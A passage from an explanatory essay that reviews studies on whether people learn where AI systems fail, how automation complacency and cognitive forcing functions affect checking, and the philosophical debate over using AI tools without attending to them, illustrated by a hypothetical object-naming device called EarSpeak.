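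Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining causes this problem. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were more accurate overall, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the earlier ones had predicted correctly. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a training method that penalises new errors, which can preserve more of what users have learned, often with little loss of accuracy.

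The new errors in the game followed a rule, so workers could eventually learn it. But a user who doesn't know about an update may see a familiar tool start to fail for no apparent reason.

### Telling people the pattern

If people learn slowly from experience, developers could tell them where an AI tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined how many of a language model's errors such lessons could cover. They used 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted into 49 skills, and looked for skills where the model got at least one problem in three wrong. (They excluded one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier.)

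GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who had learned to avoid GPT-4o for that skill would still be unprepared for almost 89% of its errors. Those errors aren't necessarily random, because they may depend on features that the skill labels don't describe. Two models are too few to show that errors generally become more scattered as models improve.

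Stringham and colleagues found that teaching people failure patterns made them better at predicting when a model would go wrong, but not more accurate when they worked with the model. They point out that someone may know not to trust the model's answer and still be unable to solve the problem. This couldn't happen in the assembly-line game, because the compute button always supplied the right answer.

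### What people expect an AI to find difficult

People already have expectations about where an AI will fail. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same things as a person. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, and it failed about a fifth of those at every level of human difficulty.

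Next, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, with small payments for accuracy. Their estimates averaged about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. A separate group of 222 made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and their averages fell from about 85% to 30%. People gave difficulty about half as much weight for ChatGPT as for a person, but difficulty did not help predict ChatGPT's mistakes at all. Checking only the harder half of its answers would have caught about half of its mistakes, the same as checking half the answers at random.

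This shows that people expected a particular pattern in ChatGPT's failures that wasn't there, but the failures may still have followed some other visible feature, such as the topic or the wording. The model is also long out of date, and the match between human and AI difficulty may be different for newer models.

*Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people expected an AI to perform better than another person and to vary less between types of question. In the experiment, 203 participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how many they had got right, and how many an AI or another person would get right. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions on average, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. But the researchers had chosen AI models whose scores on each topic were similar to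 those of the human partners.

People seem to expect an AI to be evenly good, which gives them little reason to doubt any particular answer. Expecting even performance would make sense for a fault with no pattern if people also had a realistic idea of how often the AI is wrong.

People also draw conclusions from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the other answer did not change the estimate. Software could partly predict from the questions when people would change their estimates, which suggests that people generalise in consistent ways.

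These habits can mislead people about capable models. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees it solve the harder problems may reasonably, but wrongly, trust it with the easier ones. A weaker model that can do only arithmetic might make fewer mistakes in practice, because nobody would ask it about calculus. In their analysis of real models, larger ones matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, people became overconfident about the largest models after seeing only a little of their work.

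### How people react to the failures they see

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people lose more confidence when an AI fails at something easy. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to a branching diagram of seven. They made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

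Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right one. The computer drew a random price after each bid, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This system gives people a reason to bid exactly what they think the chance is worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A person who expected the same failure rate to continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants noticed the error rate, but their bids fell by much less than it would justify. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

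People bid 23 cents on average after the tool had failed on simple diagrams and 25 cents after it had failed on complex ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. But after five errors, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid clearly less if the failures had been on simple diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the two patterns may have been equally easy to see, and so to allow for. The researchers had shown the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty to make the patterns easier to spot.

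Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with about 900 current or expecting parents and found that the kind of mistake did matter. The parents read real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. Some saw fairly reasonable misunderstandings, like answering a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others saw stranger ones, like answering it with advice about baby food. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

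The stranger answers reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the stranger answers chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. This suggests that Saira would lose more trust in EarSpeak if it called a table a panda than if it called the table a desk, even if the same random disturbance caused both mistakes. Her trust would then depend partly on how odd the failures sounded, which may be unrelated to how often they happen.

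People may also blame systems that had nothing to do with a failure. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. This makes sense if the cause is a software bug that many devices share, but less so if it is a defective chip in one of them.

### Seeing patterns in random failures

There is little direct evidence on whether people see patterns in AI failures that have none. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment with randomly distributed errors. They expect people to rely less on a tool if its error pattern is hard to see than if it fails on easy tasks. Naeem and Hauser are concerned that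 people may instead keep using a tool with a hard-to-see error pattern without paying attention. Which of these happens may depend on how often the tool fails, because people are very likely to notice three errors in ten but may well overlook one in a hundred.

The closest evidence comes from another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, which tested whether practice corrects a false expectation. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and saw whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. The AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who should solve ten more problems of each type. The best choice was a person for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would average 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would average 13.2.

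The result depended on how the researchers presented the AI. When they gave it a name, Morgan, and a human-like style, 34% of participants gave it all the problems and 55% made the best choice. When they presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% gave it all the problems and 73% made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a human-like AI encourages people to assume that it has difficulty with the same problems they do. If they see it do better than people on hard problems, they conclude that it must also do better on easy ones.

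Luck may explain some of the poor choices. If a participant gave 15 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI, the AI would do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time by chance. The experiment was also small, with 59 participants in one group and 58 in the other. An earlier sample of 309 participants, who weren't told which problems were grade-school or high-school level, showed the same effect on how often participants gave everything to the AI, but no increase in how often they made the best choice.

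False patterns are easy to find by accident, as with the irrelevant details in Saira's diary. Suppose Marvin's errors were completely random, and that each object was equally likely to be red or blue, round or square, and large or small. Marvin's first three mistakes would match in any one feature a quarter of the time. The chance that they matched in at least one of the three features would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{4}\right)^3 \approx 58\%$$

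The worker who began by distrusting only small red circles had made this kind of mistake about colour. In that game, the worker eventually found the true rule after seeing the AI make more errors. If the errors were random, there would be no true rule to find, and a worker who gave up one false rule could soon find evidence for another.

Acting on a false rule also costs money. If Marvin were right 90% of the time about every kind of object, accepting an answer would earn an average of 2 cents. A worker who decided that Marvin was bad at blue objects, and computed all of those, would give up an average of 2 cents each time. The worker would avoid some mistakes, but on average no more than by computing the same number of red objects.

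A false rule about when an AI fails can be harder to correct than one about when it succeeds. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with 60 decisions, participants saw only the result of the option they had chosen. In the paper's mathematical model, someone under these conditions can refuse to use an AI indefinitely, however good it is, because they never see it succeed. If Saira wrongly decides that EarSpeak is bad at tables and stops using it for them, she may never discover how many it would have named correctly. If she wrongly believes it is always right about chairs, she will keep relying on it until it eventually gets one wrong, which will correct her belief only if she notices the mistake.

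## Do people keep checking an AI that usually works?

A user who can't predict which of an AI's answers will be wrong can still catch mistakes by checking answers as they arrive. But checking takes effort, and when a system is nearly always right, most checks find nothing. People often monitor a machine less closely because it has worked well so far, and then miss its failures. Researchers call this automation complacency. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

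### A steady aid and a changing one

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects people's performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had already described what appears to be the same experiment in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992).

In that report, 24 adults used a flight simulator to do three tasks at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised a computer monitoring four gauges. Now and then, a gauge's pointer drifted away from its normal position. The computer usually detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the problem within four seconds. When it missed a drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had about ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers had told the participants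 that the computer wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable moments. For the first group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 in every block for half of these participants, and 9 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between catching 14 and catching 9 from one block to the next.

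The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, people with the changing computer caught significantly more of its misses, and after the fourth block they were catching over 80%. People with the steady computer continued to catch few. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned off the computer's help. The steady-computer group then improved but still didn't catch up.

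The number of failures doesn't seem to explain the difference. The steady computer left either two or seven malfunctions per block for the participant to catch, and the changing one left 4.5 on average. If having more failures to catch kept people alert, those with seven should have done best. They did not differ significantly from those with two, although both groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

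Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first use it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. A computer whose reliability keeps changing gives them a reason to reconsider.

Complacency also depended on having other things to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very well, however reliable the computer was. When they had several tasks, the difference between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes.

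It is debatable whether complacency is a mistake. In the 1992 report, the researchers had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so some of their neglect of the gauges was just following instructions. It can also be sensible to check gauges less often when a computer catches seven of every eight malfunctions. That reasoning applies less to the participants whose computer missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, yet they did no better.

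### Why steady random faults resemble the constant condition

The steady computer missed malfunctions at a constant rate, but participants couldn't predict which ones it would miss. Saira likewise can't predict the errors of an EarSpeak that gets one word in a hundred wrong regardless of place, hour or weather. She never has a bad afternoon with it that might make her reconsider how far to trust it. The version that failed mostly on hot days would be more like the changing computer, because a run of mistakes on a hot day could remind her to pay attention.

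Random failures are less evenly spaced than those in the experiment. If Saira hears 50 words a day and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, she will hear no mistakes on about 60% of days, one on 31%, and two or more on 9%. But most days will look alike to her, and she will notice even less of the variation if some of the wrong words sound plausible.

The computer in the experiment failed far more often than this, and participants used it for only two hours. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that even when automation is 99% to 100% reliable, complacency could limit how well people cope with a complete breakdown, but they did not test this. Their participants could also see every failure by looking at a gauge, whereas Saira may not be able to tell that "desk" is wrong even when she listens carefully.

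Long use may also make people worse at judging an AI's work, because someone who mostly approves the work gets little practice at doing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight matters most in rare events and in situations that demand skill and familiarity, and that automation leaves people least prepared for these.

Some researchers want to make an AI's reliability seem less constant to its users, but their ideas are proposals, not results. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes making security staff review a sample of the cases that software would otherwise handle alone, partly so that its reliability doesn't appear constant to them. A researcher interviewed by Harvard's D3 institute suggests adding a small, realistic number of errors to an AI's output to keep people checking.

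### Losing trust after one visible failure

People can also do the opposite and stop using a helpful system because they have seen it fail. False alarms are a common cause. They are hard to overlook because the user responds to each one and finds nothing wrong.

The distrust can spread to systems that had no part in the failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2022) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 people, on failures in public services such as law enforcement and the allocation of benefits. People generalised more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a person's.

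The four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* each found the same asymmetry in a different setting. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That may be true of a single EarSpeak between software updates, but it is a poor reason to distrust another company's device.

This suspicion is different from anger. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found that 250 participants felt stronger negative emotions about errors by people than about errors by AI, whether the error was minor or severe. The two findings are compatible, since someone can be angry with a careless pharmacist without concluding that all pharmacists are careless.

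One failure doesn't always make people give up on a system. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people used the tool less the more errors they had seen. If everyone had given up after one error, further errors couldn't have reduced use.

Whether a failure leads to complacency or abandonment should depend largely on how visible, how early and how costly it is. A simple model shows why. Suppose Saira starts out with a mild expectation that EarSpeak works, as if she had already seen it fail once in 50 uses. After $n$ uses of her own in which she notices $k$ failures, she estimates the failure rate as

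$$r = \frac{1+k}{50+n}$$

Suppose also that a wrong word does her 30 times as much harm as a right word does good. Relying on the device is worthwhile as long as she thinks it fails less than once in 31 uses, or about 3.2% of the time.

If the first word is wrong and she notices, her estimate of the failure rate rises from 2% to 3.9%, and she puts the device away. If the first failure she notices comes at the 200th word, her estimate is only 0.8%, and she carries on. If she has noticed no failures by then, because there were none or because they sounded plausible, her estimate is 0.4%, and she has even less reason to check. But if the failure at the 200th word causes a bad fall, and she now decides that a wrong word does 300 times as much harm as a right one does good, she will tolerate a rate of only 0.33%, so 0.8% is too high.

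When a fault has no pattern, luck alone can therefore determine which users of identical devices stop using them and which come to rely on them. In this model, a failure that does 30 times as much harm as a right word does good makes Saira stop if she notices it within her first 11 uses. If the true failure rate is 1%, about one user in ten would have a failure that early. Some of the other nine would go on to rely on a device with the same fault.

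People probably don't weigh evidence this evenly. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, connect the timing of errors with recency bias, the tendency to give the latest events too much weight. Recency bias would make a late failure more damaging to trust than the formula implies, but also help trust recover after a run of good answers. The formula also leaves out the strangeness of a mistake, which affected parents' trust in the parenting chatbot described earlier.

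### How many planted errors do people catch?

The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* led to an experiment on complacency, in which Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The researchers set up the agent to write correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed an automatic test, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, its code passed the test but contained a silent defect. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

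Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time was a better sign of whether they had fixed it. Tasks took 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

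Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects in each half of the experiment.

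| Stage reached | First three tasks | Last three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Obtained evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect by any route | 28% | 51% |

People checked about as often in the second half, but they recognised and fixed significantly more defects. Practice may have helped, as may the feedback the researchers gave them between the halves on their first three solutions. One participant had been sure of all three, learned that one was wrong, and began to suspect traps. Ordinary users rarely get a report on the mistakes they missed, so the 28% from the first half is probably the better guide to everyday use. Even that may be too high, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, many more than most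 people would expect from a good tool. It could also be too low, since one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers cautiously take this to mean that a failure revives people's attention only briefly.

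The drop to 9% is larger than fading vigilance alone would explain. Participants whose silent defects came before the visible failure in each half fixed 39% of those defects, so if extra vigilance simply wore off after a correct task, detection should have fallen to about that level. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and some defects were much harder than others (participants fixed 8% in one task and 75% in another). The analysis adjusted for difficulty, but six people are too few to show how long vigilance lasts.

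Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success, so frequent use of such tools doesn't seem to teach people to check them well.

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people check an AI better when they understand how it works. The study involved 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. Everyone then wrote a job application letter with the assistant, which offered up to five suggestions at a time. The researchers had planted a grammatical or spelling error in two of every five suggestions.

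People who had seen the longer video knew more about the system but left significantly more errors in their letters. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6% contained a planted error, compared with 14.6% for people who had seen the shorter video. If people had ignored errors when choosing, the figure would have been about 40%, so both groups were avoiding some of the errors. By a rough calculation, people with the shorter video picked a faulty suggestion about a quarter as often as a clean one, and people with the longer video a little under half as often.

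One explanation from Rismani and colleagues is that learning how the assistant worked made it seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. But the evidence that understanding does harm is weak. The difference in the share of faulty suggestions was not statistically significant, and it came from an exploratory analysis. In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way, with 11% for those who saw the longer explanation and 22% for the others. Also, by chance, 67% of those with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those with the longer one. The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that a lesson in how an AI works doesn't by itself make people catch more of its mistakes.

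All the participants noticed that the assistant made errors, but some still accepted faulty suggestions. These errors were easy to recognise, unlike a wrong fact or a missing refund. Rismani and colleagues point out that accepting them may sometimes have been reasonable for people who cared more about finishing a letter than polishing it. Much the same defence applies to the people who neglected the gauges.

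### Do prompts that make people think first help?

If people don't check on their own, the software can make them stop and think. Designers call such a feature a cognitive forcing function. It may be a checklist, a question the user has to answer, or a timer that prevents a quick click on "accept".

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues with 200 online workers. When a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, people did better with forcing functions, which are meant to make them think before accepting a suggestion, than with explanations of the AI's reasoning. Explanations are a fairly weak comparison, since another study described in the article found that they could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Participants disliked the forcing functions,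 and those who already tended to enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

The results are less clear for longer pieces of AI work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review five AI-written plans and drafts, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the unstated assumptions behind the AI's plan. Another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

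People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who imagined a changed step accepted the most. Only these two groups differed significantly from each other, so neither exercise was clearly better than no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this holds only in comparison with the other exercise.

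The paper's further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the unadjusted figures. It ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order, with the assumptions group least accurate and significantly worse than the group with no prompt. It also shows people as more accurate on the faulty drafts than on the sound ones, while the unadjusted figures show the reverse. The analysis may have predicted mistakes where the paper reports correct judgments. If so, the assumptions exercise would have roughly halved the odds of a mistake compared with no prompt. As published, the results don't establish whether the exercise helps.

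The prompts did not significantly increase the overall mental workload that people reported. People rated the exercise about changing a step as more helpful, but those who did it accepted the most faulty drafts. A company that chose between prompts by asking its users could easily pick the wrong one.

A plain warning is easier to give than an exercise. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. But a bias pushes answers in a consistent direction, so people who have been warned can look out for it. If a fault has no pattern, people can be warned only that some answers will be wrong.

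Prompts have a similar limitation when faults are rare and random. The software can't detect which answers are wrong either, so it has to interrupt the user for all of them or for an arbitrary sample. If EarSpeak made Saira confirm every word, she would confirm 99 correct words for each mistake. At five seconds each, her 50 words a day would take about four minutes to confirm, and she would meet a mistake only every other day. She would probably soon be confirming words without thinking about them, or leave the device at home. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate this kind of friction when the stakes are high, but says users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions.

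## Can someone use an AI without attending to it and still notice that it has gone wrong?

Checking every answer is tiring, and few people keep it up. It would be easier to stop attending to an AI while it works, as long as something drew the user's attention back when it failed. Philosophers disagree about how reliably this happens. Wheeler argues that people miss the faults of a tool they aren't attending to, so designers should keep some kinds of AI noticeable. Naeem and Hauser reply that people can rely on an AI without attending to it and still become aware when it malfunctions. Wheeler was thinking of strange classifications, not random ones, and Naeem and Hauser give random faults only a paragraph, so it isn't obvious how well either view applies to them.

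### From the hammer to the extended mind

The example of the carpenter who stops noticing the hammer comes from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), which describes three ways of encountering a tool. The hammer is "ready-to-hand" while the work goes smoothly. If its head comes loose, it becomes "un-ready-to-hand", and the carpenter notices it as a tool that needs repair. It is "present-at-hand", an object like any other, to a scientist who measures its length and weight.

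In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, a follow-up written no later than 2021, Wheeler points out that tools can be un-ready-to-hand to very different degrees. A good driver adjusts to a slightly weak clutch almost without thinking, but an engine fault that keeps coming back may force a mechanic to work out the cause from theory.

People can also stop noticing the tools they use to perceive the world. Wheeler describes experiments in which blind people wore a camera that turned its picture into vibrations on their skin. After some practice, those who controlled the camera could judge where distant objects were and reach for them. They normally stopped feeling the vibrations and were aware only of the objects. Some could feel the vibrations again with effort, but then lost their sense of the objects. A user of such a device can't easily attend to it and use it at the same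 time.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) retells their best-known example. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers where it is. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he keeps such facts in a notebook he always carries, and he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does the same job for him as Inga's brain does for her.

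Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, explain that the extended mind thesis rests on a "parity argument", which gives equivalent processes the same status whether they happen inside or outside the skull. To count as part of the mind, a tool has to be always at hand, easy to consult and reliable, as a brain usually is.

Critics of the thesis say that the tool only helps a mind that stays inside the head. Wheeler illustrates the difference with the phone numbers stored in a mobile phone. If the phone is part of its owner's memory, losing it is like losing some neurons, but if it is only an aid, losing it is a nuisance that leaves the mind intact.

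Some supporters of the thesis add that a tool must be transparent in use to count as part of the mind. Wheeler starts from this condition without defending it.

### Wheeler's argument

Wheeler's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People stop attending to a tool when they use it skilfully and nothing goes wrong, and this can happen with AI.
2. AI systems built on deep neural networks sometimes classify things in ways that no person would.
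3. A user who isn't attending to such a system may act on a strange classification without noticing, perhaps until it is too late to put things right.
4. If the system is also part of the user's mind, its classifications become the user's own unconscious beliefs, and other people may judge the user for acting on them.

Designers should therefore resist making this kind of AI transparent in use, so that people can use it without attending to it. If only transparent tools can extend the mind, designers should also resist making this AI an extension of the mind.

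The evidence for the strange classifications comes from a 2013 experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on a network that sorted pictures into cars and everything else. They altered a few pictures of cars so slightly that a person could see no difference, and the network no longer classified them as cars. Developers can add such pictures to the training data, but Wheeler compares this to flattening a lump in a carpet, because the problem tends to reappear elsewhere.

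The claim that AI can become transparent is less certain. Wheeler accepts that a talking device is more likely to stay noticeable than one that projects information into the user's field of view. Naeem and Hauser concede that nobody knows whether people can understand speech without attending to it. They assume that Saira can, and say their argument would work equally well with a device that communicated by touch.

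Whether EarSpeak is part of Saira's mind matters less in practice, because if the device misses a table, she walks into it either way.

The argument is weaker on the benefits of attending than on the dangers of not attending. If Saira attends to EarSpeak, she notices that a voice has said "desk", but that doesn't make the word sound wrong. Wheeler wants users to be able to check an AI's verdicts against their own view of the world, which helps only if they have one. When a failure is plausible and follows no pattern, attentive and inattentive users may hear the same thing and have equally little reason to doubt it.

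### A tool that works like a road sign

Wheeler doesn't want AI to interrupt people all the time. The architect Usman Haque has proposed buildings that hold a kind of conversation with the people inside them, but Wheeler doubts that people want misunderstandings and arguments with their technology. Wheeler instead wants some AI to be "music not muzak". The Muzak company piped in background music for workers to hear without listening to it, whereas ordinary music invites people to listen without suggesting that anything has broken.

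In the later paper, Wheeler develops this idea by comparing it to following signs. A driver on the way to Edinburgh Castle sees a sign and turns right without interrupting her driving. She still notices the sign, so if it points away from where she thought the castle was, she can stop and think. In the earlier paper, Wheeler gives a map app's spoken directions as another model. By that standard, EarSpeak may already be close to the middle way, since it gives its answers aloud.

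Wheeler uses two shopping trolleys to show what could go wrong and what might prevent it. The iCart, a real device, had a display in its handle that showed which of three health categories each product belonged to. Wheeler imagines a later version that has learned its categories by deep learning and shows them as colours. Shoppers would respond to the colours without thinking about them, so the system's odd classifications would sometimes lead them to buy unhealthy snacks. The same thing would be more worrying in decisions with serious moral consequences.

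The other device, built by Vaiva Kalnikaitė and colleagues, clipped onto an ordinary trolley. Its lights showed how far a product had travelled and whether it was organic, and a small face showed how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said it did not disturb their shopping, although it slowed them down. When the face was neutral or negative, they scanned more alternatives. Wheeler takes the slowing as a sign that the shoppers could assess the device critically.

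That seems too generous. The shoppers were reconsidering their groceries, not doubting the device. If it had shown the wrong number of lights for a tin of beans, few of them could have known it was wrong, because they were using the device to find out how far the beans had come.

Wheeler calls the proposal speculative and underspecified, but also sees two obstacles to the more obvious remedy of making AI intrusive. First, deep learning is so successful that people will probably ignore calls to make it less convenient. Second, designers often can't show users the reasons for a classification because nobody knows them.

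### When the help disappears

Hernández-Orallo and Vold worry about what happens to people when an AI they depend on stops working. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the person that improves their thinking, and whose loss takes away all of that improvement, or more if the person's own ability has declined. Suppose someone could find eight addresses out of ten before they had a navigation app, and all ten with it. If they can find only five without it after years of use, losing the app means they can find five fewer addresses, even though it had helped them find only two more.

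Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who gets around the city very well with her app but could hardly do so without it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold think the danger lies with the person who suddenly has to manage alone, not with the AI or the combination of the two. They therefore want certification to examine what happens when an extender changes or stops working, as well as how it performs in normal use.

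An unpatterned fault can leave the user without the AI's help and unaware of the loss. If the taxi driver's screen goes dark, she knows that she has to find the way herself, but if the app gives her one wrong turn, she doesn't know that its help has failed. A plausible wrong turn gives her no sign of trouble, and according to Telakivi and colleagues, she doesn't question the app when everything seems to be going well.

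Hernández-Orallo and Vold also expect manufacturers to place responsibility on the user, as software licences usually do. Telakivi and colleagues list mistake and inadvertence among the conditions that normally excuse people from blame. A driver who had no way to recognise the wrong turn can fairly claim that excuse, even if a passenger misses a flight as a result.

### Amna and the silent doors

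Naeem and Hauser begin their reply to Wheeler by arguing that many unreliable tools will never become transparent. For example, Amna buys an early version of EarSpeak that misses closed doors. Whenever it is silent, she has to work out whether the way is clear, so she can never stop attending to it. She gets annoyed and returns it.

In another version of the story, the shop won't take it back. Amna decides to believe EarSpeak when it speaks and to conclude nothing from its silence. This takes effort at first, but eventually she follows the rule without thinking and uses the device transparently. Her way of using the device is now reliable, even though the device is as faulty as before. Naeem and Hauser stress this difference because what matters to someone's beliefs is the whole process that produces them, and the technology is only part of that process.

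Amna's rule works only because the fault has a pattern. The failures all happen when EarSpeak is silent, and she can tell when it is silent. If the fault had no pattern, no such rule would help her, because the words she still trusted would be as risky as the ones she ignored.

Whether a user returns a device also depends on the kind of fault. Amna sends EarSpeak back because its failures are frequent and hurt. She would have no such reason to return a device that calls a table a desk every few weeks, as Naeem and Hauser accept. Their argument about Amna therefore shows that the problem is smaller than Wheeler feared, but faults with no pattern are still part of it.

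### The table in Saira's kitchen

Naeem and Hauser next argue that using a tool transparently doesn't prevent someone from examining it. They suppose that Saira is a computer engineer with access to EarSpeak's code and data. After bumping into several tables, she studies the device and finds that it is malfunctioning. She could even have EarSpeak read out the analysis software's results, so she would be using the device while investigating it.

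This works for a lasting defect in the code but wouldn't work for a bit that flipped once, because then the code is fine and the flipped bit may be gone. Even a lasting bug can be hard to find. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to track down the one that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. Saira also investigated only because her bruises had made her suspicious.

A failure can also attract attention by itself. Saira is in her kitchen and knows there is a table in front of her, but EarSpeak says nothing. The silence conflicts with what she knows, so she notices the device, as the carpenter notices a broken hammer. Naeem and Hauser point out that people treat their own eyes the same way. Someone who glimpses a lion in a dark city street doesn't believe it, and becomes aware that their eyes are unreliable in poor light.

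But Saira noticed the failure only because she already knew about the table and didn't need EarSpeak to find it. In a friend's new flat, she would take the same silence to mean that the floor was clear. If a quarter of EarSpeak's mistakes concern things she knows about from another source, she would catch only that quarter, however alert she was, and those mistakes are the least likely to hurt her.

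She can still use her kitchen to estimate how often EarSpeak fails elsewhere. If the fault really has no pattern, it is as common at home as anywhere else, so the mistakes she catches at home are a fair sample of those she misses outside. Two mistakes in 200 words about familiar objects would suggest, very roughly, a failure rate of 1% everywhere. But if the fault has a pattern, this estimate could be badly wrong. If EarSpeak had trouble only with glass tables and she didn't own one, she could test it at home for years and find nothing wrong. She can't tell from two mistakes which kind of fault EarSpeak has.

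### Epistemic integration

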